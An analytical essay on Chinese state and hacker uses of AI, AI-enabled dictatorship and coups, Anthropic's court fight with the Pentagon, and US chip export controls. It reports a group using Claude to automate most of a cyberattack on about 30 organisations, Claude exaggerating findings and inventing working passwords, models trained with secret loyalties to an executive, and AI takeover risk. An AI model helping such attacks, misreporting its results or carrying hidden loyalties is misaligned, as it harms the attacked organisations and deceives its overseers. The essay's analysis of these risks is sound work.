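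OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes similar cases from later that year. One user wanted help with plans and publicity for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs. OpenAI could not tell whether any Chinese government body had used either system. It thinks these were individuals using ChatGPT on their own, not whole agencies adopting it.

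The requests have continued. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that asked for help designing social media monitoring systems. The same accounts used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the accounts asked for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically.

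These reports show what some officials and contractors want, but they are a poor guide to what the state has. OpenAI can see only its own users, and a Chinese agency would be unwise to enter important secrets into an American chatbot. OpenAI also has a stake in how China's use of AI is portrayed, since it presents itself to the American government as a builder of "democratic AI" in competition with Chinese AI. The outside evidence it found for some of its claims is therefore especially useful.

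### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan involved fake social media accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

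The refusal did not stop the campaign. OpenAI found its hashtag on several websites, next to cartoons that OpenAI's models did not seem to have produced. Four of the five cartoons from one account were labelled as AI-generated. But the campaign failed to attract much attention. No video that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views, and most of the posts on X had no likes or replies.

The user's other reports described a much larger effort, which the police called "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 people were working on it in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams mostly ran AI models on their own computers, though the user had ChatGPT edit the reports. One monthly report said that the teams had tried the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, along with YOLOv8, an image-recognition system that is also free to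 download. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it makes sense, because an American company cannot see how the police use a model on their own computers.

Few people saw most of the posts. One unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments.

But much of the effort went into frightening particular people, so reach may be the wrong measure. According to the user's reports, operators spread a fake obituary of one dissident, filed thousands of complaints to get another's X account restricted, and posed as American immigration officers to warn a dissident in the United States. OpenAI found traces of some of this online. A false obituary had spread in 2023, and X had restricted the targeted account by late November 2025. The user also claimed that some targets had stopped posting altogether, which OpenAI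 could neither prove nor disprove.

This kind of harassment predates language models. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of running fake accounts and disrupting dissidents' livestreams. AI makes such work cheaper, especially in foreign languages, but the police still had hundreds of people doing it in 2025.

### Censorship inside the models

The Chinese state also controls what Chinese chatbots tell their users. Since August 2023, it has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train or filter their models to comply. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI software, put 1,360 politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek-R1. The model refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo had chosen subjects that it expected the Chinese government to care about, so the model would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary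 questions about politics.

A confident answer that follows the Chinese government's line is harder for users to spot than a refusal, which shows that something is missing. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested for comparison. The center is part of a government that wants American models to win, but others can run similar tests because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

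Because the weights are published, people can also undo some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. But few ordinary users will do this. If Chinese open-weight models become the cheapest choice for schools and newspapers in poorer countries, their censorship will spread with them. This is one of the better reasons to care which country's models the world uses, and it applies even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

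Limiting China's access to frontier AI would do little to curb censorship, which requires little technical skill. It might even make Chinese companies rely more on giving models away, since that is a good way to win users for a product that is not the best.

### Espionage

Chinese hackers have also used American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group whose targets included Taiwan's chip industry and American universities, and whose work resembled that of hackers serving Chinese intelligence. The group used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and fix its software. OpenAI concluded that the hackers became somewhat more efficient but gained no new offensive abilities. They also looked into using DeepSeek to automate more of the work.

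A month later, Anthropic reported that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said the group had broken into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign, with people stepping in at only four to six important points in each attack. It called this the first documented case of a large cyberattack carried out without much human intervention. It also said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

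Several outside security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic did not publish the evidence behind its attribution to China, or the technical traces that defenders normally use to check such a report and to search their own networks for the same intruder. Some researchers doubted that the hackers could get so much more out of Claude than honest users could. Others pointed out that the group had relied on common tools and had failed against most of its targets. Anthropic admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

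The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, and gives little indication of who did the difficult parts. A model could do most of the work by handling routine tasks while people choose the targets and decide when to go further. Even so, automating the routine work lets a group attack many more organisations with the same staff. It seems likely that hackers used Claude to automate a large part of a real campaign. The attribution to the Chinese state is also plausible, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for it.

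This case gives the strongest support of any here to the view that access to frontier AI matters. The hackers chose an American model, presumably because it was the best for the job. But they used it through ordinary accounts, so limits on chip sales would not have stopped them. Better checks on customers might have, though such checks lose their value as free models improve. The UK AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025. Even with that lag, by the summer of 2026 a group like GTG-1002 could have downloaded a model about as good as the one it had used.

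### The People's Liberation Army

There is less evidence about the Chinese military, and plans are easily mistaken for weapons. An army may publish research on a system, invite companies to build it and buy a prototype before giving it to soldiers. Most of the public evidence about language models in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) concerns the early stages of this process.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at PLA-linked institutions had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. This was a research project, built on a model that was far from the frontier even then. It showed that the researchers were interested in military uses of language models, and that Meta's ban on such uses could not stop anyone who had already downloaded the weights.

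By 2025 the PLA's interest had moved to Chinese models. In October a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records found a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen. Such a notice is good evidence that someone in the PLA wants a system and has money for it, but it doesn't show that the system exists or works. Reuters could not confirm that all the products described in the records had been built.

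Two of its examples sound more impressive than they are. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that could supposedly use DeepSeek to carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Arms makers like to show off new products, and presenting a vehicle doesn't mean it has been delivered. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. The speed is useful only if the assessments are good, and the researchers were judging their own work.

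The public record probably leaves out the PLA's most important AI systems, since the most sensitive ones would not appear in public notices. The available notices suggest that the army is using models Chinese companies already publish, much as the provincial police do. A model that summarises reports or sorts satellite images doesn't have to be the best in the world, as long as it runs on the army's own computers and is cheap enough to use everywhere.

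### How much depends on the best AI

The table sets out what each use ran on and which kind of denial, if any, could have prevented it.

| Use | What it ran on | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition by local police | Chinese companies' specialised software | Possibly limits on older chips and cameras |
| The Xinjiang platform | Databases, checkpoints and large numbers of officers | Very little |
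| Harassment of dissidents | Hundreds of staff and, reportedly, open-weight models | Platforms removing accounts; fewer open-weight models |
| GTG-1002 | An American frontier model | Stricter checks on Anthropic's customers |
| Military trials of language models | Mostly DeepSeek's open-weight models | Possibly fewer chips for DeepSeek |

Supporters of denial can fairly reply that although a small team can try out a free model on one computer, reading a whole country's messages would take a lot of chips. As a rough estimate, if a billion people each send 100 messages a day, and each message is 50 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), that makes five trillion tokens a day. If one chip can read 10,000 tokens a second, the job needs about 5,800 chips.

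That is a small number for a state whose companies build data centres with many times as many chips. The police could also cut it by 90% if they first used simple keyword filters to discard messages. Chip controls might make this kind of surveillance more expensive, or force the police to compete with companies for computing power, but the controls would have to be extremely tight to prevent it.

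Aschenbrenner and others who fear a Chinese superintelligence could accept all of this. They want to deny China a technology that does not exist yet, and they use the record mainly as evidence of what its government would do with more power. The record is strong evidence of the government's intentions. Police bought facial recognition to deal with protest, and the authorities in Xinjiang used an unreliable system to decide whom to investigate, apparently without worrying much about the errors. It would be naive to expect the same government to be gentler if it had better tools.

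Better AI could matter most where the state still depends on people. The police in Xinjiang needed officers to knock on doors, and the campaign against dissidents needed hundreds of operators to write posts and invent complaints. Those workers cost money, and some might refuse an order or leak a copy of an app. AI that could do their jobs would remove one of the few practical limits on authoritarian rule, which is why some people fear it could make a dictatorship permanent.

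## Whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent, abroad or at home

Every dictatorship so far has depended on large numbers of people who could have refused to serve it, so rulers have always had to worry about how many would refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because security forces would not storm the Russian parliament. One person's refusal is rarely enough to stop a ruler. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and the Chinese leadership replaced him and sent the army in anyway.

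The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent has four steps:

1. AI does the work of soldiers, police, officials and other workers, so their refusal no longer matters.
2. AI monitoring finds opponents before they can organise.
3. AI systems don't grow old, so the regime can outlive its ruler.
4. No foreign power is able and willing to overthrow it.

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses the general danger, which he calls "value lock-in", in chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). AI is software, so people can copy it exactly to new machines. An AI could therefore keep enforcing the values of whoever was in power when it was built, long after they had died. Aschenbrenner uses this argument in his case for winning the race. He imagines robot police and soldiers that obey a single leader, and AI that tests every citizen for disloyalty.

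### Replacing the people who can refuse

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. If AI also ran the factories and offices, a general strike would achieve nothing.

A ruler could not replace everyone at once, though. Robots have advanced more slowly than software, so for some years human soldiers would guard the factories that made their replacements. They would have good reason to act against the ruler while they still could. Even after they were replaced, somebody would have to maintain the software. A few hundred engineers are easier to watch than an army, but each could do far more damage than one disloyal soldier.

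The ruler could escape this problem by letting AI do the engineering, but then he would depend on the AI. A commenter in the forum discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily also use people to keep it in check. An AI with its own aims would have an excellent opportunity to take power. This risk makes a permanent human dictatorship less likely, but an AI takeover would also be bad for the population.

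### Finding opponents and outliving the ruler

Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer, read all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He also worries about personal AI assistants that learn about their users over years and gradually change the users' opinions.

Even very accurate monitoring would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one million of a country's billion adults are organising against the government, and that an AI classifies 99% of people correctly. It would find 990,000 of the organisers but also flag about ten million other people, so roughly ten in every 11 suspects would be innocent. A government that needed those people's labour could not lock them all up, but it could watch them more closely at little cost. The authorities in Xinjiang tolerated a great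 many errors.

The succession problem is harder to solve than the third step suggests. If the AI obeys whoever holds the top office, ambitious people will fight over the office. If it follows the founder's instructions after his death, they have less to fight over, but nobody can correct the AI when something happens that he did not foresee. A ruler might also hesitate to build a system whose instructions he could not change, in case he later changed his mind.

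A dictatorship is unlikely to be permanent if it has even a small chance of falling each year. With a 5% chance, it would last 20 years on average. That 5% might consist of 2% for a coup, 1% for a revolt, 1% for a succession crisis and 1% for everything else, such as a lost war. If AI removed the first three dangers completely, the average would rise to 100 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the total risk would have to fall below 0.07% a year. Rendall and colleagues reason similarly about nuclear deterrence, which they think is almost certain to fail in the long run even though it has worked so far.

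These numbers are invented, and the yearly risk may not stay constant, since a regime that survived its first century might use the time to remove the remaining dangers. A dictatorship's probable fall after 100 years also matters little to people who spend their whole lives under it. The evidence that AI could make a dictatorship last much longer seems fairly good, but the evidence that it could make one permanent is weak.

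### Rivals abroad

Foreign rivals could end such a regime, and Amodei considers two reasons to think they would keep it in check. One is nuclear deterrence, but he is not confident it would work against a powerful AI, which might attack the satellites that detect launches. The other is that countries will develop defences against drones, hacking and propaganda, but he argues that these will require AI about as powerful as the attacker's, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI.

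But a balance of power would not protect people inside a dictatorship. Amodei compares this possibility to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several great powers cannot defeat one another but each represses its own people. A regime can last without conquering the world if it is too dangerous to invade, as nuclear-armed states already are.

Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. The United States could win the race and still leave a billion people under that kind of rule, unless it was prepared to overthrow a nuclear-armed government. The lock-in argument is therefore a stronger case for stopping China from dominating other countries than for expecting an American victory to free the Chinese.

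### How a small group could seize power

Nothing in the first three steps is specific to China. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, deals with seizures of power by small groups in any country, including established democracies. Leaders of a coup usually need many people to help or at least stand aside. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could reduce that need:

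- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could insist that military and government AI obey him personally, and then use it to replace officials who might object.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company executive could have engineers train hidden loyalties into a model. If the army later used the model, it might appear to work normally until the executive needed it. A model that helped to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.
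- **Exclusive access.** The people in charge of a leading AI project could use systems much better than anyone else's to plan a coup, hack computers or design weapons.

Outside inspectors could check models for secret loyalties, and developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup. Giving several institutions access to the best models would prevent exclusive access, but it would also give spies more targets. Here, the goal of winning the race conflicts with the goal of keeping the United States a democracy.

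Katzke and Futerman argue that a national superintelligence project would make a successful coup far more likely, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment controlled it. They want superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But somebody has to choose those principles, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country in a race would have enough time or openness to choose them well.

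They even suggest that superintelligence may be incompatible with democracy, in which case the best available outcome would be an enlightened despot. This goes too far, because Congress, the courts and the states could have powerful AI of their own, and rival systems could check one another. But these checks would fail if one project's AI could defeat all the others, and a project designed to give the United States a decisive advantage over China would be trying to build such an AI.

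Amodei also worries about the danger at home. He ranks the actors he fears in order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. The Decoder notes that Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. It accepts that this does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's stated limits, but thinks his products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

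### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court over who could set such limits. Anthropic was selling to the military partly because of competition with China, since Amodei thinks democracies need military superiority over autocracies. But he wants them to use AI "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he urges great caution with fully autonomous weapons.

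In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's account that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for these purposes. The dispute was therefore mainly over who would decide how Claude could be used.

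President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk to national security. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these measures and calls the record the government submitted to justify them "slim".

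Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Department had violated the company's right to free speech, and struck down one of the two designations. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she found officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government and had no basis they could state for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

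On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) has the fullest account of the reasoning. The majority said that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Department could reasonably fear that the company would block work the Department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The two judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives, so they could uphold the designation without disputing Lin's conclusions.

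Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She wrote that a supplier's honest and open enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while her two colleagues worried that Claude was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

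The ruling lets the Department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the Department, but it does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

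### Who should be able to refuse

The government has a good argument that does not depend on anyone wanting to spy on Americans. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, says that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Requiring the army to get a chief executive's permission would not strengthen democracy. Nobody elected Amodei, and he himself lists AI companies among those who might seize power.

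But "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Amodei gives the example of a government that records every conversation in public places. He thinks this would probably be constitutional. Until now it would have been nearly useless, because no agency had enough people to listen, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. AI could therefore remove a practical protection that Americans have relied on before Congress replaces it with a legal one. Amodei would prefer new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, and either would be a better safeguard than a clause in a company's contract.

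A company that restricts its model is in some ways like a soldier who refuses an order. It can be replaced, as General Xu was, because the Department can buy AI from another supplier. One supplier's refusal would protect people only if the others refused too, and competition for military contracts gives each of them a reason not to.

The case gives mixed evidence about how well a democracy would cope with more powerful AI. A company publicly defied its government, sued it twice and won once, which would be very hard to imagine in China. But the government tried to cut the company off from every defence contractor because it would not remove two restrictions, and the record the government produced to justify this was thin.

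The judges also gave weight to urgency. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the harm of judges managing how the military gets vital AI during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That war had already begun, but if judges came to see the race with China as a similar emergency, the government could make the same argument for as long as the race went on.

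### What a race does to a democracy's safeguards

A democracy has safeguards that the Chinese system lacks, but they work only under certain conditions, and a race would tend to undermine them.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What a race could do |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and Congress | People know what the government is building | Keep the most important work secret |
| Courts | Time, and judges willing to doubt officials | Give judges a reason to defer |
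| Officials and soldiers who can refuse | People at each stage of carrying out an order | Reward whoever automates those stages first |
| Rival companies | Several developers with comparable models | Put the best model in one national project |
| The press | Insiders who can report abuses | Make it a crime to talk about the project |

Rendall and colleagues stress that secrecy would make it harder to have a proper public debate about the risks. Katzke and Futerman think a racing project would necessarily develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input, and that this would also undermine America's moral claim that it should be the one to win.

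The United States was still a democracy when the Manhattan Project ended, so a secret, urgent project under central control does not always lead to dictatorship. But the people who controlled the atomic bomb had little use for it against their fellow citizens, because it could not arrest a senator or read a journalist's messages. An AI that could run an army could probably also run a police force.

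### The case for a democratic winner

Supporters of racing can accept all this and still prefer an American victory, because China is already a dictatorship and the United States only might become one. An American president who wanted to rule for life would have to defeat Congress, the courts, the states and the voters, whereas a Chinese leader has already overcome most such obstacles. Amodei rightly puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list, partly for this reason.

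Even if an American victory would be much safer than a Chinese one, racing could make a lasting dictatorship more likely. Suppose that such a dictatorship would follow 50% of Chinese victories and 10% of American ones, and that without a race the United States has a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence first and China has a 40% chance. The total risk is then 26%. If racing raises the American chance to 70% and changes nothing else, the total risk falls to 22%. If racing also raises the risk of dictatorship after an American victory to 20%, the total rises to 29%. In this example, racing lowers the total risk only if the risk after an American victory stays below about 16%.

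Nobody knows the real numbers, and these leave out war and loss of control. But they are still a reason for people who fear a Chinese dictatorship to care a great deal about how the United States gets ahead. A secret national project might increase the US lead, but it would give a few people enormous power. Refusing to sell advanced chips to China might also increase the lead, and it wouldn't give anyone in Washington an army of obedient machines.

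## United States export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines needed to make them, out of China. It wants to keep its lead in chips and slow China down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. But the rules have changed direction so often that they are hard to judge as a single policy. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, and in November 2026 it restricted the same companies' access to such chips in other countries.

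### Why chips

A spy can send an algorithm abroad in an email. Chips are much harder to copy, because very few companies can make good ones:

- Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI. AMD and Google are among its few serious rivals.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of these companies' most advanced chips.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on them.

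The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one of these machines to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes fairly advanced chips for Huawei by printing each layer in several passes with older machines, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

The United States can control chips made in Taiwan because it claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology, and TSMC's factories use many American tools. The seller of a controlled chip needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. For years the bureau applied a "presumption of denial" to sales to Chinese buyers, so it nearly always refused them. American firms also need a licence to ship to foreign companies on the bureau's Entity List.

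### Checking a chip against the thresholds

The bureau scores each chip's processing performance by multiplying the number of operations the chip performs, in trillions a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 on the rule's measure of computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then produced the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it to China without a licence.

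In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about exchanging data, so a score of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under control. It also began to control weaker chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer could otherwise have used several small chips in place of a large one. These were controlled if they scored at least 2,400 in total and 1.6 per square millimetre, or at least 1,600 in total and 3.2 per square millimetre.

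Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits. It scores 2,368 (148 × 16) with an area of 814 square millimetres, or 2.9 points per square millimetre.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Data exchange (GB a second) | Points per mm² | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |
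| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |

The H20 was better at running trained models than its score suggests. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, and the H20 reads memory about twice as fast as the A100. The rules therefore did more to stop Chinese companies from training models than from running them.

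### A worldwide rule that never took effect

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly free access, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many chips they could import. The framework also covered the weights of the most capable closed models.

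Small orders were exempt. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that each customer could have received chips with a combined performance score of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H200s.

Chip companies and partner governments protested the rule. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not produce one for 18 months. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the rule wasn't "worth replacing".

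### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. This amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, so the reversal led to few sales.

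President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200's score is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the threshold of 2022. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, officials replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The Federal Register (2026) and Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describe conditions that include these:

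- Sales to China must not reduce the supply for American customers.
- China can receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers do.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

The administration kept the resulting licences confidential until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published information from the applications (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications, and that Nvidia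 and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31% of the total. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't show that the army would have used the chips, but the bureau would have had to rely heavily on the companies' own promises that the army wouldn't.

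Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the bureau approved. None had arrived by May. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia said in November that it had made limited shipments and then stopped. Nobody has published a total for deliveries.

Kessler's department had also put off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, reportedly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip".

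### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. The range is wide because smugglers don't make their records public. The middle estimate was 140,000 chips, which would be enough for a large data centre.

American prosecutors allege that in one case smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines, so that the real ones could go to China unnoticed, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb China's access* (2026). In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

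The largest known inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. American authorities also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for the Chinese government, which Beijing denies.

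The Commerce Department delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List although the Treasury had wanted this for months, according to Financial Times reporting in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. It listed Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries in late November 2026. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Megaspeed is still only suspected of smuggling chips. Many lawyers thought that renting chips to Chinese customers in another country, unlike smuggling them, was legal.

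### Rented chips and the November rule

Once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, some rented time on chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, which they could use remotely from China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

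On 16 November 2026 the bureau filed a 132-page rule against this practice, which took effect three days later. The bureau's press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which suggests that the Commerce Department had not wanted the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule's two main parts.

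Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. They also need one to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, and data centres that share work count as one.

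That limit is equal to about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with a similar score. A company with 760 H200s could do the same amount of work in about five months, so the rule still allows a model like V3, but nothing close to a frontier training run in 2026. The limit may restrict companies less if they only want to run finished models, because they can serve different customers from separate data centres, and the rule counts data centres together only if they are linked.

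The bureau may not have the authority to restrict remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that the export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, since the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. The bureau had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental, which surprised companies that had built data centres for Chinese customers. Those companies have until mid-February 2027 to get licences.

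### Four bills

Members of Congress from both parties want to add four bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) and Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) describe what the bills would do:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Lets Congress block chip exports to adversaries; the House committee's version bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years |
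| Chip Security Act | Makes companies track the location of advanced chips |
| Match Act | Presses allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department power over computing that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to two in January 2026, and the Megaspeed inquiry has increased support for all four bills. But by the start of December Congress had passed none of them and had only a few weeks left before newly elected members took their seats. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped a chip provision from the previous defence act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the November rule, said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

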